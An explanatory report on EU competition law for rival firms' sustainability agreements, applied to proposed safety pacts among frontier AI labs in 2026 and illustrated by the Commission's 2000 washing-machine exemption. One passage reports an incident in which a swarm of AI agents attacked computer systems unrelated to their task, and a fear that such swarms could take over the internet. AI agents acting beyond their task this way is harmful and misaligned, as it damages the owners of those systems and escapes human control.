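# EU sustainability agreements as models for cooperation on AI safety

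## What EU law asks of an agreement between rival firms

European Union competition law is based on the premise that each firm decides for itself what to make, what to charge and when to bring it to market. In a sustainability agreement, competitors instead decide together to do something for the environment, animals or workers, such as withdrawing a polluting product or paying growers a living wage, and they may stop competing on that point. EU authorities have dealt with such agreements for decades, approving some and fining the firms behind others. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now want to cooperate on safety, and the sustainability cases are the closest precedents.

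Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) governs agreements between rival firms, whether they concern sustainability or AI safety. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces it together with national competition authorities, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg has final authority over its interpretation. The same rule was numbered Article 85 until 1999 and Article 81 until December 2009, so older documents use those numbers.

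### The ban

Article 101(1) bans agreements between firms that may affect trade between Member States and that have as their "object or effect the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition". The Treaty's examples include agreements that fix prices, share out markets, or limit or control production, technical development or investment. An agreement that breaks the ban is void. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), which governs how authorities apply the article, lets the Commission fine each participant up to 10% of its total annual turnover.

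The ban is broad. The Treaty's word for a firm, "undertaking", covers any body that offers goods or services on a market, whether or not it seeks a profit. An agreement also does not need to be signed. In April 2020, while the football season was suspended because of the pandemic, the clubs of the Portuguese first division agreed by videoconference not to hire any player who had unilaterally ended his contract because of COVID-19. Their league announced this in a press release, most of the second division joined the next day, and the Portuguese competition authority later found an infringement. The clubs appealed, and the resulting judgment from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), is a good recent guide to how judges apply Article 101(1).

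Judges first look at an agreement's object. Some kinds of coordination, such as price fixing, limiting production capacity and dividing up customers, reliably do serious damage to competition. Agreements of this kind restrict competition "by object", and an authority that establishes this need not examine their effects. To decide whether an agreement belongs in this category, judges examine its content, its economic and legal context, and the aims it objectively pursues. They must interpret the category narrowly, but firms cannot escape it just by showing that they meant no harm to competition or that they also had a legitimate goal.

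On that last point, the Portuguese clubs had the unusual argument that a football league needs reasonably stable squads. Otherwise the richest clubs could take the others' players halfway through a season, so the pact arguably protected competition on the pitch. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that this could count as an aim favourable to competition, and left the final classification to the Portuguese court. It contrasted the case with one where the firms' other goals are "possibly legitimate but neutral from a competition standpoint". Cleaner air seems to be a neutral goal, which is why an environmental motive carries so little weight at this stage.

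Any other agreement breaks the ban only if it restricts competition "by effect". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), the authority must show that appreciable harm to competition is reasonably probable. Normally that means defining the market and showing that the firms have some power over it. The harm can be to competition on price, output, quality, choice or innovation. For example, two phone makers that agree to hold back a better battery until next year have stopped competing on innovation, even though they have not agreed on prices.

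### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

An agreement caught by the ban is still lawful if it meets the four conditions for exemption in Article 101(3). For example, two bakeries in the same town could agree to share a delivery van, even if the ban caught their agreement, as long as it met all four conditions.

1. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. The shared van does this if it runs full where two vans ran half empty, so that each loaf costs less to deliver.
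2. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The bakeries pass if their customers get cheaper or fresher bread, and fail if the owners pocket the whole saving.
3. Every restriction must be indispensable to the benefit. Sharing a van may require a common timetable, but it does not require a common price for bread.
4. The agreement must not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. Two bakeries out of ten leave the town plenty of choice, and ten out of ten may leave it none.

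An agreement must meet every condition to qualify. In principle any type of agreement can qualify, even a restriction by object, though the Commission thinks severe restrictions are unlikely to.

Whoever alleges an infringement must prove that the agreement restricts competition, and firms that want the exemption must then prove that it meets all four conditions. This division is harsh on the firms when the restriction is by object, because the authority only has to establish what kind of agreement it is, while the firms have to supply the evidence about benefits, prices and alternatives.

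### From permission to self-assessment

For the system's first four decades, a firm that wanted an exemption normally had to notify its agreement to the Commission, which alone could grant one under Regulation 17 of 1962. Bellis (2023), in *The Undue Reliance on Article 101(3) TFEU*, tells the history from the viewpoint of a Brussels competition lawyer. The Commission at first treated any limit on a party's freedom of action as a restriction of competition, so even a manufacturer's promise to supply only one distributor in an area needed an exemption. Tens of thousands of notifications arrived in the mid-1960s, too many to decide one by one, and the Commission obtained the power to exempt whole categories of agreement by regulation. Its monopoly on exemptions also gave it leverage, because firms would rewrite their contracts to get approval.

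Regulation 1/2003 ended this on 1 May 2004, and pending notifications lapsed. Since then an agreement has been lawful if it meets the four conditions and unlawful if it does not, with no decision needed. National authorities and courts can apply the whole of Article 101, including the exemption. Firms assess their own agreements, usually with expensive advice, and may learn whether they were right only when an authority investigates or somebody sues. The Commission can still declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the EU's public interest requires it, but firms have no right to demand such a declaration. According to Bellis, the Commission had not based any individual decision on Article 101(3) between the changeover and December 2023.

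Older decisions were made under a different system. When the Commission approved an agreement between washing machine makers in 2000, for example, it was using a power to grant permission that it has since given up. Bellis recalls that officials in those years checked the four conditions perfunctorily, without elaborate economic analysis. A favourable decision from that period is good evidence of what the Commission was willing to permit, but weaker evidence that firms could prove the same case today, when they bear the burden of proof and risk a fine if they are wrong. On the other hand, some agreements that needed an exemption under the old, broad idea of a restriction might not breach Article 101(1) at all now.

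### How the 2004 guidelines narrowed the benefits

The Court of Justice and the Commission once took a broad view of what counted as a benefit. In its *Metro* judgment of 1977, the Court accepted that steadier employment could count under the exemption because it improved the general conditions of production. When the Commission exempted a joint Ford and Volkswagen factory in Portugal in 1992, it noted the thousands of jobs the factory would bring to a poor region, but added that jobs alone would not have been enough. Gjendemsjø (2024) finds in *Sustainability agreements and Article 101(3) TFEU* that various public interests counted as relevant benefits in earlier judgments and decisions.

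The Commission issued its guidelines on 27 April 2004, four days before the new system began, and they replaced this loose practice with an economic test. The first condition now required efficiency gains, meaning lower costs or new and better products. Firms must explain what the gain is, how the agreement causes it, how large and how likely it is, and when it will arrive. The causal link must normally be direct, so a claim that the agreement will raise profits, some of which the firms will then spend on research, is too remote. Safety can count when it is a feature of the product, as in one of the Commission's examples, a joint venture to develop a tyre that does not collapse when punctured.

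The fair share condition tightened more. "Consumers" means the firms' customers and buyers further down the chain. As a group, they must end up no worse off, so better quality or some other benefit must fully offset any price increase. The gain must generally arise in the same market as the harm. Suppose paint makers agree to stop using a cheap solvent that poisons a river, and each tin then costs one euro more. Buyers across the country pay for a benefit to villagers downstream, which counts on the 2004 reading only insofar as the villagers buy the paint. The European Commission allowed a narrow exception for gains in a related market, provided that substantially the same consumers bear the harm and enjoy the benefit.

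Firms must also discount future gains, because a later gain is worth less than a present loss of the same size. At an illustrative rate of 5% a year, a gain of €100 that arrives in ten years makes up for about €61 of loss today. This makes it harder to justify agreements that impose losses now to prevent damage much later.

The Commission still counts goals from elsewhere in the Treaty, but only to the extent that they fit within the four conditions, which in practice means expressing them as value for the buyer. It also rejected outright the argument that a restriction secures fair conditions of competition for everybody, which firms often make when they fear being undercut by less scrupulous rivals. It held that setting fair conditions is the legislator's job.

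The narrowing was a response to decentralised enforcement. When a single institution granted every exemption, it could weigh jobs or regional development against prices and answer for the result. Once dozens of authorities and every national court could apply the same provision, such weighing began to look like judges making political choices, and making them differently in each country. Gjendemsjø relies on this decentralisation, along with legal certainty and democratic legitimacy, to argue that only economic efficiencies should now count. Bellis argues instead that a framework built around efficiencies for the buyer suits agreements with collective benefits badly, and that the Commission should stop relying on it. Both accounts seem to describe the guidelines correctly. But the guidelines do not bind national courts, and the Commission expressly left the case law of the Court of Justice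 untouched, so *Metro* still has some force.

### Restrictions that come with a legitimate aim

Agreements can also escape the ban on grounds that the Court of Justice developed case by case and that do not appear in the text of the Treaty. In *Albany* (1999) a Dutch textile company objected to compulsory membership of its industry's pension fund, which employers and unions had set up by collective agreement. The Court held that collective agreements meant to improve working conditions fall outside the ban by their nature and purpose. *Wouters* (2002) went beyond labour relations. The Dutch Bar's rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants restricted competition, but the Court let it stand because the Bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. *Meca-Medina* (2006) applied the same reasoning to the anti-doping rules that had led to the suspension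 of two long-distance swimmers.

This route is attractive to anyone with a public-interest aim because a firm that succeeds by it does not have to show that buyers were compensated. Bellis suggested in December 2023 that agreements to cut carbon dioxide emissions would fit this route better than Article 101(3).

On 21 December 2023 the Court substantially limited the *Wouters* route in three sports cases: *European Superleague Company*, about the power of football's governing bodies to approve new competitions; *International Skating Union*, about similar rules in skating; and *Royal Antwerp*, about quotas for home-grown players. It held that the *Wouters* reasoning does not apply to restrictions by object, which are lawful only if they meet all four conditions of Article 101(3). According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Changing the law without admitting it* (2024), this reversed the earlier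 position, under which a measure that met the *Wouters* test was not a restriction at all, so there was no need to examine its object or effect. Ibanez Colomo (2026), a competition law scholar, regards the limit as an obvious clarification. The dispute matters mainly for reading commentary from before 2024, some of which assumes that *Wouters* applies more widely than it now does.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since repeated the limit, in the Portuguese football case and again in July 2026, in a dispute over the German football federation's rules on players' agents. The 2026 judgment, *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV*, sets out the conditions under which agreements that are not restrictions by object can still qualify for the exception. The rules must pursue a legitimate public-interest objective that is not itself anticompetitive. They must be suited to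 achieving it, no less restrictive measure may work equally well, and the harm to competition must not be out of proportion to the aim, in particular by eliminating all competition. Whoever invokes the exception must prove all this with convincing arguments and evidence. Rules can qualify even if they affect outsiders, such as agents who do not belong to the federation. If a package of rules contains parts with distinct aims or effects, each part must pass separately.

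It is less clear who may still use the public-interest route. The leading cases involve bodies that make rules for a profession or a sport, and the Portuguese clubs acted together with their league. The Court's general wording covers agreements between undertakings, so it does not exclude a pact among a few manufacturers, but applying it to one would be new. Rivals who agree to produce less of something harmful are in the hardest position. If judges find that the pact restricts competition by object because it limits output, the firms cannot use the public-interest route. They must instead rely on Article 101(3), and the Commission's guidelines on that article mostly do not count benefits to people who do not buy the product.

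The companies that train the most capable AI models sell competing services in the EU, so Article 101 applies to their agreements on testing, releasing or delaying those models. Several of them now want to make such agreements for safety reasons. Unless a legislator or the Commission gives them more latitude, they must assess the agreements themselves and bear the burden of proving any exemption.

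## The safety agreements AI companies have proposed

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for the same customers, but for several years they cooperated a little on safety, mostly by exchanging warnings and making promises that each could keep in its own way. In September 2026 the heads of several labs went much further and called for slower AI development. Within eight days, consumers filed an antitrust suit against four of the companies.

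### Four types of agreement

The proposals differ greatly in how much competition they would remove, so judging all "safety cooperation" together under Article 101 would be of little use. They fall into four types.

| Type | What the labs agree | Closest real instance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-information sharing | To tell each other about dangers, incidents and attacks | The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, 2025 |
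| Common testing standard | To run the same minimum tests before a model is released | The White House accord, September 2026 |
| Release condition | Not to release a model that lacks stated safeguards | The Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
| Joint slowdown | To delay, cap or pause the development of more capable models | Anthropic's proposed limits on the rate of progress, September 2026 |

Sharing risk information is the best established of the proposed agreements. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. If one lab discovers a trick that gets its model to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, other labs' models may well have the same weakness, and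 a warning lets them fix it without affecting anyone's prices. The legal risk grows when a warning also reveals commercial information. A lab that tells its rivals that an unreleased model has become very good at hacking also reveals roughly how strong the model is, and perhaps when to expect it. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill, backed by US Senators Banks and Schiff in July 2026, that would give labs a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing threat information.

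A common testing standard requires every participant to spend time and money on tests. The labs might agree, for example, not to release a model until an outside team has spent two weeks trying to make it carry out a cyberattack. Each lab would still decide what to build, what to charge and what to do if the test went badly.

Under a release condition, a company can no longer decide freely whether to release a model. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so the commitments are closer to sixteen separate promises than to one shared rule. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rather have the state decide. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026),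 he called in June 2026 for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If a law set the condition and an official applied it, there would be no agreement among the labs.

A joint slowdown would restrict competition most. Labs compete mainly by releasing better models sooner, and the Treaty's examples of banned agreements include agreements that limit technical development.

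In practice the types overlap. Two weeks of testing is also a short delay, and a release condition so strict that no lab can meet it amounts to a pause.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand people at AI labs asked for a mechanism to pace development, and an Anthropic researcher later resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

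By "pacing" Amodei does not mean a halt. Labs would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for anyone else.
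2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step is the one that matters for competition law, because it combines a common testing standard with a joint slowdown. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The third step would bind states, so Article 101, which applies only to undertakings, would not cover it.

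Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without the talks themselves creating legal problems. This was a fairly modest request, since governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. However, a waiver limited to talks would leave open whether the labs could lawfully carry out any slowdown they agreed on.

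Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier, called embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Musk posted that "Dario is right". Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He also wrote that safety measures "have significant costs" and would slow progress.

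The pledge on evaluators seems fairly safe under competition law. A company may copy a rival's good idea, and Altman said pacing had already been a main topic inside OpenAI for some weeks, which suggests the company was deciding independently. It would be riskier for two labs to agree on how much access evaluators should get, or how long to hold back a model while they work.

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page document calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

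- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to work out safety standards and good practice. These meetings may matter more for competition law than the four layers, because rivals that meet regularly to write common rules can end up discussing release dates too. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism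 and police yourselves". Because companies sign the accord voluntarily, the president's signature would not by itself take the arrangement outside Article 101.

Amodei moved further towards legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. It would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators.

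On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The proposal is framed as a release condition, but it would work as a joint slowdown whenever safeguards lag behind. It relies on agreement between labs, whereas a legislator would impose the wait Amodei proposed in November. In the EU, that difference could determine whether Article 101 applies.

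### Objections in the United States

In the first legal challenge, *Buist v. Anthropic*, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI in breach of the Sherman Act, the US statute against agreements in restraint of trade. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs allege harm to paying customers. A subscriber gets a weaker model for the same money if the labs hold back a better one.

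The companies can point out that calling publicly for the industry to slow down is different from agreeing to do so, and that Amodei presented his limits as a later step that would need government help. But when rivals endorse each other's plans within a day, it is easier to argue that they already have an understanding. The suit has no force in Europe, though a European authority could use the same posts as evidence, just as the Portuguese authority could use the football league's press release.

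The Trump administration also criticized the idea of an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. In business jargon, a moat is whatever keeps rivals out, so the administration was accusing the leading labs of seeking protection from competitors. The request Law360 describes is much broader than the permission to talk that Amodei asked for in September.

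Other critics share the suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere is a smaller competitor, so Gomez has a commercial interest too, but it is one that competition law exists to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has less to lose from a rule that slows everybody down, even if its fears are sincere.

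For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked a group of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the rollout of AI need special protection. Almost none wanted Congress to pass an exemption. The most common view was that existing law can handle such agreements but that guidance from the agencies would help, for example through a business review letter, in which the US Department of Justice states whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. One respondent noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Because the experts were invited, their answers are a better guide to the range of professional opinion than to how common each view is.

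One respondent to that poll objected, fearing that US agencies would start to weigh harm to competition against other kinds of benefit, which the Supreme Court arguably ruled out in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court refused to consider this argument. EU law allows firms to make such an argument under Article 101(3), though they must prove the benefit in terms the Commission accepts.

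In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that several existing avenues, with different degrees of protection and oversight, already give the labs more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. This seems right for exchanging warnings and probably for testing, but it is much less convincing for a cap on development, where the labs most want legal certainty.

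### The European response

Europe's first reaction was to defend its existing rules. On 14 September Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, said that the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries, as RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026) reports. In her State of the Union address two days later, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing the development of frontier models. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) adds that she promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries. She could support such cooperation between governments without approving of any pact between labs.

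On 17 September the EU's top antitrust enforcer took a different view, saying that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The enforcer also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The two European statements are compatible if public authorities set the pace of AI development and companies keep competing within it. They are hard to reconcile with a slowdown that the labs arrange among themselves, because the labs justify one by claiming that competition makes AI more dangerous.

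EU law already requires part of what the labs propose. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. None of these duties caps the rate of progress, but they do reduce what an agreement on testing or incident reporting could add in Europe. A lab defending such an agreement would have to explain what it achieves beyond the law.

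The labs also cannot get the kind of antitrust clearance from the European Commission that Amodei sought in Washington, because the Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Constantin notes that nobody had asked the Commission for such clearance as of mid-September.

### An earlier test against Article 101

In a 2021 article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, five years before the labs raised the question, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers might conflict with EU competition law, chiefly Article 101. One of them, the assist clause, goes further than anything the labs proposed in 2026. OpenAI included a version in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building highly capable AI first, and to start helping it. Hua and Belfield found that some forms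 are in more tension with the law than others, and that companies can reduce the tension by designing their cooperation carefully.

Their work supports sorting the proposals by type, but it predates two changes in the law. The Commission's 2023 guidelines offer a soft safe harbour for some sustainability standards, and under the judgments of December 2023, restrictions by object can no longer be justified on public-interest grounds. A lab planning a joint slowdown today would have to take both into account.

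## The washing machine agreement the Commission approved in 2000

Under a release condition, AI labs would agree to keep models without certain safeguards off the market. Europe's washing machine makers made a similar agreement in 1997 about machines that used too much electricity. The European Commission exempted it after putting a money value on the pollution avoided and comparing that with the extra price buyers would pay.

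The title of the Spanish edition of Decision 2000/475/EC, the European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), gives a misleading date, since the text cites a regulation from June 1999. The manufacturers' association, CECED (2004), dates the approval to 24 January 2000. The news agency Agence Europe reported it on 11 February 2000 in *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000).

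### What the makers agreed

CECED, which represents European makers of household appliances, notified the agreement to the Commission in October 1997 on behalf of Electrolux, Bosch-Siemens, Whirlpool, Candy, Miele and others. Together the participants sold about 90% of the washing machines in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Their share reached 95% after more makers joined, among them Arçelik of Turkey.

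EU energy labels already graded washing machines from A (best) to G by the electricity they needed per kilogram of laundry. At 0.30 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilogram, a five-kilo load takes 1.5 kWh, and at 0.24 it takes 1.2. The makers promised four things:

- to stop making or importing machines of classes E, F and G after 1997, and of class D after 1999, with exceptions for some small, vertical-axis and slow-spinning models
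- to help bring the average for all machines made down to 0.24 kWh per kilogram by the end of 2000
- to report their figures every year to an independent consultant, who would add them up and check progress
- to teach customers to wash with less energy, and to spread energy-saving technology.

The first promise would remove 1,718 of the 2,730 models on offer in 1995, just under 63%. But classes D to G accounted for only 10 to 11% of the machines sold in 1997, roughly as many as Austria, Sweden and the Benelux countries bought together. These classes made up more than a third of some large makers' machines, though none of these makers produced only those classes.

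Upgrading a machine to class C cost the maker between €6.30 and €60, or 1.2% to 11.5% of the average selling price. According to one estimate from the parties, prices would rise by 1 to 2% in northern Europe but by 8 to 14% in southern Europe and the United Kingdom, where people bought more of the inefficient machines.

### Why the ban applied although output did not fall

The European Commission examined each promise separately. It found nothing wrong with the average of 0.24 kWh, because the makers had not divided the target into quotas or set each one's contribution. A few months later, according to Agence Europe's *Voluntary agreement between European manufacturers of electric motors to reduce sales* (2000), it also found no restriction of competition in a looser scheme, in which about twenty firms with 80% of EU sales had agreed to halve their sales of inefficient motors by 2003.

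The Commission also accepted the reporting system because it considered the exchange of data necessary for tracking progress. Sales figures broken down by efficiency class would be useful to a rival, but the consultant kept each maker's data confidential and released only totals for the previous year. The Commission did not object to the promise to educate customers either.

The Commission classed the phase-out of inefficient models as a restriction by object, yet accepted that the agreement did not directly reduce the number of washing machines. Makers would replace each inefficient model with a more efficient one, and people who need a washing machine buy one even if the price rises a little.

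The makers had restricted a feature on which they competed, and each gave up the freedom to sell a cheap class E machine. Some makers already concentrated on classes A to C, and the agreement assured them that their rivals would not offer anything below class C. This assurance was valuable because the market was stagnant. The share of households that already owned a washing machine ranged from 77% in Sweden to 96% in Spain, so makers mostly sold replacements, and the total value of sales had been falling.

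The Commission identified two further harms. Shoppers would lose the option of buying a less efficient machine, and the makers that had to upgrade would face higher costs, which would bring their prices closer to their competitors' and distort price competition.

It also reasoned that power companies would have to cut their total output by 2% because more efficient machines would need less power. That figure seems to be a mistake, since all the washing machines in the EU together used about 2% of its electricity, and the agreement would save about a fifth of that, or 0.4%. In any case, lower demand for electricity is the purpose of an energy-saving agreement, and few people would now call it a harm to competition.

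Courts now interpret restrictions by object narrowly, so they might prefer to examine such an agreement for its effects. That would help the manufacturers only a little, because an authority could probably show appreciable harm from an agreement that covered 95% of the market and was expected to raise prices.

CECED told the Commission that its members had felt bound since 1996 to act in the spirit of the agreement they were still negotiating. Several had already cut or stopped production of the classes to be phased out before the agreement was signed. The Commission treated this conduct as an agreement too, or at least as a concerted practice, which is coordination short of an agreement. The exemption applied only from the day of notification in October 1997, so it did not cover the earlier period.

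### The benefits in figures

The first condition of the exemption requires a gain in technical or economic progress, and the Commission found one in machines that wash the same clothes with less electricity. CECED estimated that by 2015, once households had replaced their old machines, washing machines would use 7.5 billion kilowatt-hours less a year, against 38 billion in 1995.

The Commission compared the agreement with the industry's past progress. Average consumption had fallen by 40% between 1978 and 1994, and at that pace another 20% would take eight years, compared with four under the agreement. The Commission also considered whether people would wash more often once washing became cheaper, and thought this was unlikely to cancel the saving.

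To assess the second condition, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits, the Commission first considered whether individual buyers would save money. A buyer would recover the higher purchase price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on how often the household washed and what it paid for power. The average machine lasted twelve years, so even a buyer who took 40 months would have more than eight years of savings afterwards. The Commission thought that prices for class A and B machines might even fall, because makers that could no longer compete by selling the least efficient machines would compete harder on other features.

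It then turned to society at large. CECED estimated how much less pollution power stations would emit in 2010, and the Commission valued each tonne at roughly what it would cost to avoid by other means. Multiplying the two gives the following amounts:

| Pollutant | Tonnes avoided | Value per tonne | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 3.5 million | €41–61 | €144–214 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 17,000 | €4,000–7,000 | €68–119 million |
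| Nitrogen oxides | 6,000 | €3,000–5,000 | €18–30 million |
| All three | | | €230–363 million |

These are presumably yearly amounts. Dividing 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 7.5 TWh gives about 470 grams per kilowatt-hour, a plausible average for European power stations at the time.

The Commission concluded, on assumptions it called reasonable, that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of buying more efficient machines. It did not publish the calculation. If the ratio refers to the yearly amounts above, the extra cost to buyers was at most about €33 to €52 million a year. CECED put annual sales at more than 11 million machines, and perhaps 1.2 million of those were in classes D to G in 1997. The extra cost would then be at most about €28 to €43 for each machine upgraded, which fits the Commission's range of costs.

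The saving of 7.5 TWh does not fit so well. The 120 million machines in EU homes used 38 TWh a year, or about 320 kWh each. Upgrading one machine in nine could not save that much, because each upgrade would have to save well over 500 kWh a year, more than the average machine used. The mismatch probably arises because the Commission measured the improvement against the models of 1994, when inefficient machines were evidently much more common than in 1997. Makers anticipating the agreement caused some of the change between those years, but some would surely have happened without it.

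A consistent comparison would therefore count either a smaller saving or more upgraded machines. If half of the 11 million machines sold each year had needed an upgrade, at the midpoint cost of €33, the extra cost would have been about €180 million a year, and the pollution avoided would have been worth one to two times as much. Buyers would also have saved on electricity, so the agreement would still have looked worthwhile, but the ratio of seven depends heavily on the assumptions behind it.

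The Commission itself mentioned another weakness, that power stations could cut the same emissions more efficiently at source, but it still counted the emissions cuts as a benefit. The decision was more careful than the perfunctory checks Bellis recalls from the period, although most of its figures came from the industry that wanted the approval.

### The alternatives and the competition that remained

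On the third condition, indispensability, the Commission noted that the makers had not prescribed how to meet the minimum. A firm could, for example, use less water or fit a better thermostat, and it remained free to design everything else. The Commission then considered three less restrictive options and rejected each.

An industry-wide target would have let each maker sell some class E machines if it sold enough class A ones. The Commission feared that large retail chains, which had considerable bargaining power, would concentrate their orders on the inefficient machines. A maker could refuse to supply those machines, but it would then be applying the minimum standard anyway. Bringing retailers into the agreement might have solved this, but at a higher cost and perhaps with more restrictions.

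Information campaigns would have added little, because shoppers already had the information they needed from the energy label, and experience showed that they did not take the cost of pollution into account. The third option was the EU ecolabel, which identifies the products that do least damage to the environment. It does nothing to remove the worst machines, so the Commission saw it as a complement to the agreement.

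This reasoning does not fully explain why an agreement was needed. If buyers recover the extra cost within 40 months at most, and the label shows them which machine to choose, self-interest should lead most of them to the better machine anyway. Pollution that falls on other people explains why shoppers might save less electricity than would be best for society, but not why they would ignore their own bills. There may be good explanations, but the Commission did not discuss them. For example, a landlord who buys the machine does not pay for the electricity, and some households cannot spare another €50 on the day.

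The Commission also did not consider legislation as an alternative. The EU already had a model for such a law in its binding efficiency limits for refrigerators, which it adopted in 1996 and which applied from 1999. A law would have covered every seller, including those outside the agreement, and would have made the agreement unnecessary.

The agreement met the last condition, that some competition must remain, with little difficulty. The main retailers told the Commission that price, brand and technical features could matter more to shoppers than energy use. Every maker had access to the technology for classes A to C, and about 90% of machines sold already met the standard. Firms outside the agreement could still make or import class D to G machines, but few such firms were left because the agreement covered 95% of the market.

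The exemption ran until 31 December 2001, when the makers' own obligations ended. Both deadlines for withdrawing machines had passed by the time the Commission adopted the exemption, so the makers had already largely done what it approved. Mario Monti, the competition commissioner, said competition policy could accommodate environmental concerns if restrictions were "proportionate and necessary to achieving the environmental objectives aimed at".

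### What the makers did next

The industry comfortably beat its target. According to CECED, the average machine made in 2001 used 0.208 kWh per kilogram, an improvement of 30.6%. CECED acknowledged that its members were no longer formally bound after 2001, but said that "the transformation of the market is permanent". These are the association's own figures, though its consultant was the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers.

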